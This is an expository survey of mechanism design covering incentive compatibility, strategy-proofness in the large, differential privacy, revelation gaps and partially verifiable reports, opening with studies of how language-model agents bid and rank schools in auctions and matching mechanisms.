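Unlike people, the models bid too little. The most common plan in their written explanations was to bid just under the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in this one. The average absolute error was 3.20. It fell to 1.95 when the researchers added a short explanation that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what they pay, and to 1.29 when they spelled out the possible outcomes. Both improvements are statistically significant as planned comparisons, but fall just short of significance after a correction for all twenty prompts tested. Asking the models to think about their opponents' behaviour raised the error from 3.16 to 3.93.

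In the same study, four model-controlled students ranked four schools under deferred acceptance. The models put between 1% and 8% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. A brief assurance that a rejection only moves an application to the next choice reduced the average error from 4.2% to 0.2%. More capable models were already close to truthful in these tasks, so the prompts could improve their rankings only slightly.

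Results can differ sharply even between models from the same company. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two small Llama models, using bidders with values of 40, 65 and 90. The winner bid exactly 90 in every auction with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with Llama 3.1 8B, where winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The bidder with the highest value won all 60 auctions, so someone who checked only the allocations would have missed the difference. The inaccurate bids did not reduce the winner's payoff as long as the runner-up bid no more than 65, because any bid above 65 then wins at the same price.

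Hoshino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in five matching mechanisms, including the classic Boston mechanism, in which an applicant who is rejected early can lose a place elsewhere. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, mechanism, set of preferences and wording, with five applicants and five employers or schools in each trial. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easiest to find.

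The study by Cerrone and colleagues provides human results to compare with the models' results for the two sets of preferences in which the efficiency-adjusted version can be manipulated.

| Mechanism | Models reporting truthfully | People reporting truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | 87% | about 70% |

The models were more honest than people under both mechanisms. They were more honest under the mechanism where lying never helps than under the other, while the reverse was true of people. Under the Boston mechanism, the agents often misreported and frequently got a better match as a result. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, many of their lies backfired.

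The models' honesty did not always match their incentives. With Gemini, truth-telling mostly ranged from 70% to 90% in top trading cycles, where no agent can gain by lying. This was lower than in the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, which is manipulable. The models were also less truthful when the same problem was presented as a job market instead of school or nursery admissions. Some agents named the mechanism or its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither. They may have recognised a textbook case. If so, their honesty would be weaker evidence about a mechanism that no textbook describes, such as a learned auction.

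Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets of language-model agents may need stricter guarantees of truthfulness than markets of people, because these agents exploit opportunities that people tend to miss. This weakens the argument that a small gain is not worth the trouble of lying, since a participant who has software search for a good lie may need very little effort. The failed lies in the efficiency-adjusted mechanism suggest that the models tested were not yet reliable at finding good lies, at least when the rules were complicated.

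## Limiting each participant's influence: large markets and differential privacy

A designer who doubts that people will pass up a gain from lying can try to shrink that gain by limiting how much each report changes the prices or options on offer. In a large market, each report may already have little influence, because one among thousands barely moves a price. *Differential privacy* limits that influence deliberately by adding randomness to the outcome.

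In the trading example, adding traders quickly reduces the gain from lying. With one seller and one buyer, a weak trader gains 5 by lying under the plan with $y=20$ and $q=1$. Suppose the mediator runs that plan for $n$ sellers and $n$ buyers together, at one price for everyone. The price is 80 if more buyers than sellers report weakness, 20 if fewer do, and 50 if the numbers are equal. Everyone who reports weakness trades. Randomly chosen strong traders from the side with fewer weak reports fill the remaining trades and break even at that price.

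With one pair, a weak seller expects 35 from honesty and 40 from lying, as before. With two pairs, the seller expects 38.75 from honesty and 30 from lying, because a seller who claims to be strong now risks losing the sale to the other seller, and this risk outweighs the possible gain from a higher price. Honesty is an exact Bayesian equilibrium, every worthwhile trade happens, and no outside money is needed.

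A participant who knows the other reports can still profit from lying. If everyone else is weak, a weak seller who claims to be strong raises the price from 50 to 80 and still makes a sale, because the mediator needs one more seller. This gain is the same for any $n$, so worst ex post regret stays at 30 as the market grows. But with ten pairs, and each trader equally likely to be weak or strong, everyone else is weak in only about one in 500,000 markets. Interim regret is zero when there are at least two pairs.

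### Strategy-proofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, proposed a criterion that fits such cases. Let $F$ be a distribution with *full support*, meaning that every possible type has positive probability, and suppose that the others' reports are independent draws from $F$. With $g_i(r_i;t)$ for the gain from reporting $r_i$ instead of the truth, a mechanism is *strategy-proof in the large* (SP-L) if, for every such $F$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a market size $\bar n$ beyond which

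$$\mathbb E_{t_{-i}\sim F}\big[g_i(r_i;t)\big]\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } t_i \text{ and } r_i.$$

Like BIC, SP-L averages over the others' reports, but its bound must hold for every full-support distribution, not just the prior, so the designer doesn't need to know which distribution is correct. SP-L is weaker than BIC in another respect, since it requires truthful reporting to be only approximately optimal, and only in large markets. It therefore lies between the approximate versions of BIC and DSIC.

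The required market size depends on $F$. If 99% of traders are weak, a trader can still gain by lying in the trading market with 50 pairs, but not once the market reaches 100 pairs. If everyone were certain to be weak, a trader could gain by lying at any market size, which is why the definition requires full support.

An easy way to establish that a mechanism is SP-L is to show that it is *envy-free*, meaning that no participant would rather have what the mechanism gives to someone with a different report. Azevedo and Budish proved that this is enough if the mechanism treats people alike apart from their reports.

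To see why, suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a person of type $t$ considers reporting $s$. The mechanism then sees the others' reports plus one extra $s$. Given that list of reports, envy-freeness implies that a type $t$ likes what $t$-reporters get at least as much as what $s$-reporters get. So the liar does no better than an honest type $t$ would do in a market with one more $s$ and one fewer $t$. The lie can pay only through this change of one in the counts. But the counts are random anyway, so the two distributions of counts overlap almost completely. With two equally likely types and $n-1$ other participants, the part that does not overlap is about

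$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(n-1)}},$$

or 8% with 100 others and 0.8% with 10,000. The gain from lying is at most this fraction of the payoff range, apart from the tiny chance that the others include no type $t$ at all. It therefore falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. The bound can be very loose, since the trading market's gain is already zero with two pairs.

Of two common auction formats for many identical units, one meets the criterion and the other does not. In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays the same price, here the lowest winning bid. In a pay-as-bid auction, winners pay their own bids. Suppose each bidder wants one unit, there are half as many units as bidders, and values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The supply has to grow with the number of bidders, or everyone's stakes would vanish, as they did in the pay-your-report auction for a single object. The table gives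 the most that a bidder with value 0.8 can gain by misreporting when the others are honest.

| Bidders and units | Uniform price | Pay-as-bid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bidders, 5 units | 0.008 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 bidders, 500 units | below 0.00001 | 0.26 |
| No limit on size | 0 | 0.30 |

In a uniform-price auction, a bidder can lower the price only by having the lowest winning bid, and then only to the next-highest bid. In a pay-as-bid auction, an honest bidder earns nothing, and lying becomes more attractive as the market grows because the bidder can predict the cut-off of 0.5 more accurately and bid just above it. Winners who bid high also envy winners who paid less for the same item.

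### Course schedules and other bundles

Many institutions allocate goods without charging money. Budish's rule for business schools, *approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes* (A-CEEI), gives students nearly equal budgets of fake money and finds course prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats. Each student gets the best schedule they can afford. Since everyone faces the same prices, students can envy only those who happened to receive a slightly larger budget. Azevedo and Budish's theorem also covers envy that comes only from this kind of tie-breaking. *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (Kornbluth and Kushnir, 2026) reports that the Wharton and Columbia business schools have adopted the rule.

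Kornbluth and Kushnir adapt it to undergraduates, some of whom have priority because of their year or department. Students above a course's cut-off priority get seats free, those at the cut-off pay a price, and those below it cannot get in. They prove that the rule is SP-L and simulate it with preferences estimated from the schedules of 6,023 students in 756 courses. Compared with a version of the usual system, in which students choose in order of seniority and some seats are reserved, the rule left about 500 fewer students envying someone of the same or lower priority. The simulations measure satisfaction and fairness, so only the theorem supports the claim that students would report honestly. Because the theorem is about the limit, it doesn't establish how much one student among 6,023 could gain by misreporting.

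A rate of convergence helps with that. For divisible goods and values that add up across goods, Peysakhovich and Kroer (2019), in *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact*, showed that equal incomes limit the gain to order $1/n$. (Their remark that SP-L is stronger than DSIC and weaker than Bayesian equilibrium has the order backwards.)

Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, consider SP-L a weak incentive for the market as a whole. It bounds each participant's gain from lying separately, and in any finite market every participant could still have a profitable lie. A designer who relies on SP-L therefore still assumes that people accept reports that are only nearly optimal. The paper proposes *uniform strategyproofness*, which requires the probability that honesty is an exactly dominant strategy for all participants at once to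 approach 1 as the market grows.

Their rule achieves this by rounding the distribution of reported types to a point on a randomly placed grid and computing prices from that point. Suppose there are two types, 10,000 participants and grid points 0.01 apart. One report moves the share of a type by at most 0.0001, so the probability that any single report can change the rounded share is about $2\times0.0001/0.01=2\%$. In the other 98% of cases, no single participant can change the prices, so each does best by reporting truthfully and letting the rule buy their favourite at those prices. A coarser grid would make it less likely that a report could change the prices, but would fit the actual preferences less well. If the spacing shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of participants, both this probability and the rounding error go to zero as $n$ grows.

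Nguyen and colleagues compare their rules with existing ones. In competitive equilibrium from random incomes (CERI), participants get lotteries over budgets but all face the same prices. In the table, a rule is efficient if no other assignment would give everyone a better lottery, judged by rankings alone.

| Rule | Efficient lotteries | Envy-free lotteries | Strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | No | No | Exactly |
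| Harvard Business School draft | No | No | No |
| A-CEEI | No | No | In the large |
| Bundled Probabilistic Serial | Yes | Yes | In the large |
| CERI, same narrow range of budgets for everyone | Yes | Yes | In the large |
| CERI, prices computed from the random grid | In the limit | Yes | Uniformly |

CERI may slightly exceed the supply of some goods. This is hard to avoid with bundles, because lotteries that respect supply on average may be impossible to carry out together. *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026) gives an example with two students and two single dormitory rooms over four years. One student is equally likely to spend all four years in room A or all four in room B. The other alternates between the rooms and is equally likely to start in either. Each room has one occupant on average every year, but every draw assigns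 both students to the same room in two of the four years.

Echenique and colleagues' own rule randomises only over assignments that fit exactly, and its outcome is efficient given the reports. The designer first specifies a reference economy, with a share for each type and a supply per person, and picks an efficient and envy-free assignment for it. In the actual market, the rule maximises a weighted sum of reported utilities, using weights from the reference economy, and breaks ties in favour of the assignment closest to the reference one. Gains from lying vanish as the market grows and approaches the reference economy.

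This guarantee holds for every list of reports close to the reference economy, whereas SP-L holds only on average. It needs no prior and no assumption that the others are honest. But the designer must know the reference economy in advance, and the guarantee doesn't apply if the actual students are very different from it.

### Where more participants do not help

Peysakhovich and Kroer also studied a version of equal incomes meant to give two groups of people the same distribution of goods. It adjusts the reported values until the two groups look alike and then computes the market from the adjusted values. Suppose goods A and B cost the same, and someone values B 30% more than A, but the rule lowers their group's values for B. The rule may then treat this person as preferring A and spend their whole budget on it. If they overstate their value for B, they get B instead and gain 30%. This gain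 doesn't depend on influencing prices, so it remains even in an infinite market, where the rule is still not envy-free.

Peysakhovich and Kroer found that giving the disadvantaged group larger budgets leaves incentives intact. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier, 2022) likewise showed that several fairness constraints are compatible with SP-L as long as the constrained group grows with the market. If the group stays small, its members keep their influence.

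Influence can also persist because one part of a market doesn't grow. Koumpis, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied electricity markets in *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers*. Buyers report their demand a day ahead, the operator schedules generation to match, and a real-time market covers any difference on the day. Koumpis and colleagues proved that, for a consumer who owns no generators, the gain from understating demand shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of day-ahead buyers. For *prosumers*, who consume power and also sell it in the real-time market, the gain stays above a positive constant however large $n$ becomes.

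A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose prices in the two markets would be equal under honest reports, and each extra megawatt-hour bought in real time raises the real-time price by $a$. A prosumer who sells $S$ megawatt-hours there and understates their demand by $x$ earns $axS$ more on those sales. They also pay $ax^2$ more for the energy they still need, so their gain is

$$ax(S-x),$$

which is largest at $x=S/2$, where it equals $aS^2/4$. With $a=0.10$ dollars and $S=200$, that is $1,000 for the hour. The number of day-ahead buyers doesn't appear in the formula. A consumer with $S=0$ can only lose in the real-time market, and has to hope that a lower report will bring down the day-ahead price, which one buyer among many hardly affects.

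To remove prosumers' gain from lying, Koumpis and colleagues add a charge based on a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that rewards forecasts so that people do best by stating what they believe. The operator sees the reports, total consumption and past data, but not each participant's consumption, so it forecasts the real-time imbalance with and without a participant's reports and charges the participant according to the difference in accuracy. A larger charge deters lying better but costs honest participants more when their demand is unusual. If the charge is the right size, both the remaining gain from lying and the cost to honest participants shrink to zero as the market grows.

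The evidence on actual behaviour is less direct. In three European countries, day-ahead purchases persistently fell short of consumption, especially overnight and in the evening. Koumpis and colleagues argue that forecasting errors would not be so one-sided. But they inferred prosumers' contribution to the shortfall by assuming that the observed reports were close to optimal in their model, and they tested the charge on this inferred behaviour.

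### Differential privacy

Computer scientists developed differential privacy to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), noticed that it also limits what a member can gain by lying. A randomised mechanism $M$ is *ε-differentially private* if, for any two lists of reports $r$ and $r'$ that differ in one person's report and any set $A$ of outcomes,

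$$\Pr[M(r)\in A]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(r')\in A].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much one report can change the odds, and is not an amount of money. Suppose a participant's payoff from the outcome lies between 0 and $H$. Expected payoff is a sum of payoffs weighted by probabilities, and a lie can raise each probability by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. So

$$\mathbb E[u(M(\text{lie}))]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E[u(M(\text{truth}))],$$

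and the gain from lying is at most $(e^\varepsilon-1)\,\mathbb E[u(M(\text{truth}))]\le(e^\varepsilon-1)H$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 1.005% of the payoff range, or about one dollar if the range is 100 dollars.

The bound holds for every list of the others' reports, so it also limits worst-case ex post regret without requiring a prior or a large market. The designer doesn't need to know anything about participants' payoffs except their range. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) presents the inequality, applied to every possible payoff function, as an equivalent definition of differential privacy.

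The differential privacy bound also covers groups and repeated use. Avigad (2008), in slides on McSherry and Talwar's paper, gives the factor for $k$ colluding participants as $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, ten of them can raise their combined payoff by at most 10.5%. The values of $\varepsilon$ add up when a mechanism runs repeatedly, so ten rounds at $\varepsilon=0.01$ have the same bound as one round at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

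McSherry and Talwar applied the idea to goods in unlimited supply, such as music files. The most profitable price can be very sensitive to a single bid, so they choose the price at random, favouring prices with high revenue. Their *exponential mechanism* picks price $p$ with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon R(p)/2}$, where $R(p)$ is the revenue at that price according to the reports. When each buyer wants one file and values it at up to a dollar, changing one report changes $R(p)$ by at most a dollar, so the choice is ε-differentially private.

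Suppose 10,000 buyers have values spread uniformly between $0 and $1. The best price is 50 cents, which earns $2,500. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the random price usually falls within 10 cents of the best price, and the seller loses about $100 on average, or 4% of that revenue. No buyer can gain more than about a cent by lying. The expected loss is roughly $1/\varepsilon$ dollars however many buyers there are, so with a million buyers the loss would be about 0.04% of revenue.

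Privacy works here because the mechanism chooses only the price, and each buyer then decides whether to buy. The outcome of an auction for one painting inevitably reveals something about the winner's bid. In the two-person trading example, a mediator with $\varepsilon=0.01$ would have to nearly ignore the reports. The surplus would be at most 30.6, compared with 30 from a fixed price of 90 and 33.33 at the second best. Later researchers therefore often require only that a person's report have little effect on the outcomes of *other* participants.

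Reusche and Della Penna (2021), in *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy*, tried to bring the guarantee to RegretNet. Instead of training on a known distribution, they trained a separate auction on each list of bids. A bidder could therefore lie to influence the training itself, and they added noise during training to limit this. With five bidders and three items, the largest gain from lying they found was 0.337 without noise, 0.346 with a little, 0.151 with more, and 0.198 with the most, while the lowest revenue fell from 1.99 to 1.19. As they describe the algorithm, they add noise only to the part of each training step that reduces regret, and the part that raises revenue still uses the exact bids, so the $e^\varepsilon-1$ bound doesn't cover the whole auction.

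### If every report is nearly as good

Swapping the lie and the truth in the inequality shows that a lie also lowers a participant's expected utility by at most $(e^\varepsilon-1)H$. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2012) point out in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that every strategy, truthful or not, is therefore approximately dominant. Differential privacy thus gives participants almost no reason to be honest, even though it removes most of the incentive to lie.

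In the music example, suppose all 10,000 buyers report a value of 10 cents. None of them could gain more than a cent by reporting truthfully instead. But the price would be 10 cents or less with probability about three quarters, and the seller would then earn at most $900 instead of $2,500. A mechanism that is only ε-BIC can still punish many lies heavily, so people can have a strong incentive to be honest even if some lies bring small gains. A private mechanism relies on people telling the truth when they have almost nothing at stake.

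One reply is that many people would tell the truth anyway. Another is to shrink $\varepsilon$ as the market grows, which the University of Pennsylvania's *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) calls asymptotic truthfulness. With $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$ and a million buyers, nobody could gain more than a tenth of a cent by lying, and the seller would lose 0.4% of revenue. But shrinking $\varepsilon$ weakens the incentive to be honest as much as the incentive to lie.

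Nissim and colleagues instead restore the missing incentive by choosing randomly between two rules. Their mechanism usually applies the private rule, but with a small probability it applies a second rule that penalizes lying and produces a worse outcome. In the music example, the second rule could draw a price at random between 0 and 1 dollar and sell the file to everyone who reported at least that much, whether or not they still want it. A buyer with value $v$ who reports $r$ then gets $(v-r)^2/2$ less on average than by reporting honestly.

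Suppose there are a million buyers, $\varepsilon=0.0001$, and the seller uses the second rule 2% of the time. Misreporting by 10 cents costs a buyer 0.01 cents on average through the second rule and gains slightly less than that through the first, so no lie of 10 cents or more is profitable. Smaller lies may still be. The seller gives up about 4.6% of revenue, mostly because of the private rule's randomness. If there are finitely many types, lies cannot be arbitrarily small, and the lottery can make honesty exactly dominant. Nissim and colleagues obtain this without payments when participants' values are private, and their outcome falls short of the optimum by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$.

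Where payments are possible, they can make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful. If it picks each outcome with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon W/2}$, where $W$ is the outcome's total reported value, its probabilities maximise the expected total value plus $2/\varepsilon$ times their *entropy*, a measure of how spread out they are. The operator can therefore make honesty a dominant strategy by using Clarke–Groves payments that count the entropy term as part of the total value.

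## When the truthful benchmark is the wrong comparison

In the trading example, no plan can achieve more than the second best of 33.33 in equilibrium. This limit depends on the assumptions that the mediator knows the odds and keeps every promise, that every type can make every report, and that the traders settle on the honest equilibrium. If one of these assumptions fails, the traders may not reach the second best, or an untruthful mechanism may beat every truthful one.

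### Designers who do not know the prior

An operator who doesn't know the prior usually cannot work out the equilibrium strategies that the truthful version has to simulate, but the participants may know the prior. Bidders in a first-price auction who know how values are distributed can work out their own bids, and the auctioneer can run the same auction for any prior.

Feng and Hartline (2018), in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design*, liken this to a principle of network design, which leaves the work specific to each application to the computers at the ends of the network. They also proposed a measure of what a designer loses by insisting on honesty. Let $M(F)$ be a mechanism's expected performance under prior $F$ in its worst equilibrium, and $SB(F)$ the second best for that prior. The mechanism's guarantee is the lowest ratio $M(F)/SB(F)$ over all the priors that the designer considers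 possible. If $\rho_{\text{all}}$ is the best guarantee of any mechanism and $\rho_{\text{truth}}$ the best guarantee of a direct mechanism that is truthful under every one of those priors, the *revelation gap* is

$$1-\frac{\rho_{\text{truth}}}{\rho_{\text{all}}}.$$

A gap of 0 means that requiring truthfulness does not reduce the best possible guarantee, and a gap of 1 means that truthful mechanisms guarantee nothing while some other mechanism guarantees something.

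Measuring performance as a ratio affects which prices a seller should choose. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, compares three criteria for a seller who knows only the range of a buyer's value. If the range is 1 to 100, maximising the lowest possible revenue leads to a price of 1, which earns 1% of the second best when the value is sure to be 100. Minimising the largest shortfall in dollars leads to random prices above 36.79, which earn nothing from a buyer whose value is below 36.79. Maximising the lowest ratio leads to random prices over the whole range, which earn at least 17.8% of the second best under every prior. Hartline prefers the ratio when the stakes could be of any size, because the other two criteria then give only trivial answers.

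The gap is as large as possible in trade between one seller and one buyer with independent values. A mediator who knows nothing about the prior can toss a coin to choose one trader, who then proposes a price that the other accepts or refuses. If the traders know the prior, this *random proposer* mechanism achieves at least half of the second-best surplus. Hartline gives a one-paragraph proof that others credit to Ilya Segal. A trader's expected payoff is highest when they can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so each trader earns at least as much when proposing as under the second-best mechanism. Each proposes half the time, so the sum of their expected payoffs, which is the surplus, is at least half of the second best.

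The mechanism achieves 90% of the second best with Myerson's two traders, well above half. A weak seller who proposes can sell for certain at 20 or half the time at 100, and prefers 100. A strong seller also asks 100. A buyer who proposes offers 0 for the same reason. Trade happens only if the trader who receives the proposal is weak, so the expected surplus is $(100+20)/4=30$.

A truthful mechanism without outside money cannot guarantee any fraction of the second best. The prior might put all its weight on a single pair of values, so honesty, participation and the budget constraint must all hold case by case. Let $\rho$ be the lowest chance of trade among pairs in which the buyer's value $b$ exceeds the seller's value $s$, and take a pair that has this chance. The buyer could report a value just above $s$. This report would still lead to a trade with probability at least $\rho$, and the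 buyer would pay barely more than $s$ per unit of probability, since someone who really had that value must not lose. Honesty must therefore earn the buyer at least $\rho(b-s)$. By the same argument it must earn the seller at least $\rho(b-s)$, so that

$$2\rho(b-s)\;\le\;\text{the traders' combined payoff}\;\le\;\rho(b-s).$$

This is possible only if $\rho=0$. (If no pair has exactly the lowest chance, a pair that comes close gives the same conclusion.) When the prior puts all its weight on such a pair, trade is certain under the second best but almost never happens under the truthful mechanism. For example, a mediator could draw a price at random between 0 and 100 and let each trader accept or refuse it. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, but traders with values of 50 and 51 trade only one time in a hundred.

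Truthful mechanisms lose less in two other settings that Hartline reviews. In one, several bidders with independent values have the same known budget, and the designer wants the object to go to whoever values it most. In an *all-pay auction*, the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their bid. For a broad class of priors, its only equilibrium achieves the best outcome any mechanism can reach without paying the bidders.

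Suppose two bidders each have a budget of 1 and values uniform between 0 and 5.5. In the equilibrium of the all-pay auction, a bidder with a value above 2 bids the whole budget, and a bidder with a lower value $v$ bids $v^2/11$. A dominant-strategy auction cannot produce this allocation, because a bidder who beat a rival with a value of 1.5 would have to pay 1.5, which is more than the budget. Charging bidders whether they win or lose avoids this problem, but the right payment then depends on the prior. Feng and Hartline prove that the best dominant-strategy auction in this example achieves at most 99% of the all-pay auction's welfare, and that for every prior in the class a known truthful auction achieves at least $1/e$, or about 37%.

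In the other setting, a seller has one buyer and one past value drawn from the same distribution as the buyer's. A truthful seller can only use this sample $s$ to set a price. Feng, Hartline and Li (2021), in *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples*, found that a seller can do better by exploiting the buyer's knowledge of the distribution. In the version that Hartline describes, the buyer must accept or refuse a price of $0.824s$ before seeing $s$. The buyer accepts if their value is at least 0.824 times the distribution's mean, which the buyer knows and the seller doesn't. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the buyer accepts when their value is above 0.412, and the seller earns $0.588\times0.412=0.242$ on average, or 97% of the optimal 0.25. If the buyer sees the price before deciding, the best multiple of the sample is $0.75s$, which earns 0.1875.

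| Setting | Best truthful guarantee | Best guarantee of any mechanism | Revelation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller and buyer, no outside money | 0 | at least 0.5 | 1 |
| Bidders with equal budgets | 0.37 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 to 0.63 |
| Price from one sample | 0.644 to 0.648 | 0.772 to 0.931 | 0.16 to 0.31 |

The last row covers only distributions without heavy tails (those with a *monotone hazard rate*). For the wider class of distributions whose virtual values rise, Feng, Hartline and Li's mechanism guarantees 54% of the optimal revenue, and no truthful mechanism guarantees more than 51%.

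The equilibrium of an all-pay auction is optimal for every prior in the class, which no truthful auction can achieve without knowing the prior. But the auction has high regret, because someone who bids their value pays it even after losing and would gain a lot by bidding less. A reviewer who measured mechanisms like this by their regret would reject them.

Truthful mechanisms don't require anyone to know the prior, an advantage the table leaves out. The other mechanisms work only if the participants know the prior and respond well to it. If they do, a designer could also ask them to report it and cross-check their answers. Economists have designed such mechanisms that come arbitrarily close to the second best, but Feng and Hartline consider them "fragile and impractical". Hartline takes their success as a sign that the model allows too much. This objection is weaker against the budget and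 sampling results, because the all-pay auction already reaches the second best and a single buyer's report can't be cross-checked against anyone else's.

### A prior that is slightly wrong

More often the designer has a somewhat inaccurate estimate of the prior. The *total variation distance* $\delta$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If a participant's payoff always lies in a range of width $H$, switching from one distribution to the other changes the average payoff by at most $H\delta$.

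Suppose that a mechanism is BIC for the estimated prior, that types are independent, and that the true distribution of the others' types is within $\delta$ of the estimate. The average payoff from honesty may be up to $H\delta$ lower than the designer thought, and the average payoff from a lie up to $H\delta$ higher. Under the estimate, the lie did not pay, so the most it can gain is

$$H\delta+H\delta=2H\delta.$$

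The mechanism is therefore $2H\delta$-BIC for the true prior. If the estimate for each of the $n$ participants is off by $\delta_0$, the errors can add up to $\delta = (n-1)\delta_0$.

In Myerson's 5/6 plan, a weak seller gets between 0 and 66.67, depending on both reports. If buyers are weak with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, $\delta$ is 0.1 and the bound on the gain from lying is 13.33. The actual gain is the 3.33 found earlier, because honesty and lying both become more profitable when more buyers are weak. If the mediator's estimate of the share of weak buyers is too low, a weak seller gains 33.33 times the error by lying. If it is too high, the seller gains nothing. An estimate from 400 honest buyers would typically be off by 2.5 percentage points, so a typical underestimate would let a weak seller gain 83 cents by lying.

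A designer can also leave a margin for error. If the chance of trade between a weak and a strong trader is 0.786 instead of 5/6, honesty remains an equilibrium as long as no more than 55% of traders on either side are weak. When half the traders on each side are weak, the lower chance of trade reduces surplus by 48 cents.

The bound is weaker if the true types are correlated, because a rare type's beliefs about the others can then be far from the estimate even when $\delta$ is small. *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* shows that the gain from misreporting exceeds $8H\delta/q$ with probability at most $q$, where $H$ now bounds values and payments. With $H=100$ and $\delta=0.0001$, at least 95% of participants gain no more than 1.60. Expected revenue and welfare are more robust than the incentive to report truthfully. If people keep reporting truthfully,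 each changes by at most $\delta$ times its range, whether or not types are correlated.

Total variation distance can exaggerate small errors. If every possible value is a cent higher than the designer thought, the distance can reach its maximum of 1. *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (2019) uses the *Prokhorov distance*, which is small if nearly all the probability has to move only a little to turn one distribution into the other. The paper shows how to convert a mechanism that is BIC for the estimated prior into a randomised one that is nearly BIC for every independent prior close to the estimate. The designer doesn't need to know which of these priors is the true one.

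### Reports that are impossible or costly

The principle also assumes that every type can send every message. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied the case where a participant's true type limits what they can report. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, presents their example, which has one participant with three possible types and two outcomes, which could be a small and a large grant.

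| True type | Can report | Payoff from small grant | Payoff from large grant | Grant the funder wants to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 10 | 15 | small |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 5 | 10 | large |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 15 | large |

The funder can reach this goal by giving the large grant only to those who report 3. Type 2 then claims to be type 3, which type 1 cannot do. No truthful rule works, because it would have to give the large grant to anyone who reports 2, and type 1 would then report 2. The proof of the revelation principle breaks down because the operator would enter 3 for everyone who reports 2, including a type 1 who could not have reported 3 directly.

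Andrew Kephart and Vincent Conitzer showed that, without payments, the revelation principle holds if and only if misreporting is *transitive*, meaning that whenever type 1 can pose as type 2 and type 2 can pose as type 3, type 1 can also pose as type 3. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) states this result and shows that, when the principle fails, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all cases. The problem is NP-hard even with two outcomes and types that all want the same one.

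Lies may also be possible but expensive. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives an example in which Pam has a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten, and Beth wants to accept it unless it is rotten. Acceptance is worth 20 to Pam. With dyes and scents, she can make decent produce look fresh for 10, rotten produce look decent for 10, and rotten produce look fresh for 30. If Beth accepts anything that doesn't look rotten, Pam spends 10 to disguise a rotten crate. If Beth accepts only crates that look fresh, Pam disguises decent crates but not rotten ones, so Beth accepts exactly the crates she wants even though Pam lies about the decent ones.

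If Beth can adjust the price, she can do better. She accepts crates that look decent but pays 10 less for them, which leaves Pam no reason to disguise a rotten crate. Pam's payoff from a decent crate is the same as before, and Beth keeps the 10 that Pam would have spent on dye. Payments don't always help. Kephart shows that, when payments are allowed, the revelation principle holds in general if the costs satisfy a *triangle inequality*, meaning that posing as a distant type directly never costs more than the two steps through a type in between. The inequality may fail for two types only if no chain of possible lies leads back from the second to the first. Kephart and Conitzer (2021) later published these results in a journal article with the same title.

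Strausz restores the principle by treating the evidence as part of the outcome. Applicants can claim to be any type, and the rule specifies both a grant and the message they must send to get it. In the grant example, type 2 honestly claims to be type 2, and the funder offers the large grant on condition that they also send message 3. A type 1 who made the same claim could not send that message. Kephart objects that this doesn't help a designer find the best mechanism, because the hard part is still working out which evidence to ask of whom.

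The usual benchmark can also be too low when traders can present evidence. If the strong traders in Myerson's example can prove that they are strong, weak traders cannot pose as them, and the split-the-difference plan reaches the first best of 35. Singh and Wittman (2001) noted more generally that partial verification may allow efficient trade between a buyer and a seller where it would otherwise be impossible.

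### More than one equilibrium

Incentive compatibility ensures that honesty is an equilibrium, but there may be others. Even the second-best plan for Myerson's traders has a bad equilibrium. Suppose that sellers always claim to be strong and buyers are honest. A weak seller earns 33.33 either way, so lying is a best response. A weak buyer buys at 80 with probability 5/6, which is better than claiming to be strong and never trading. Trade happens only if the buyer is weak, and then only with probability 5/6, so the surplus is $\tfrac56\cdot30=25$.

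In this case the mediator can fix the problem by lowering the chance of trade from 0.833 to 0.83. A weak seller then strictly prefers honesty whatever weak buyers do, and a weak buyer strictly prefers it whatever weak sellers do. Honesty becomes the only equilibrium, and the surplus is 33.30, three cents below the second best.

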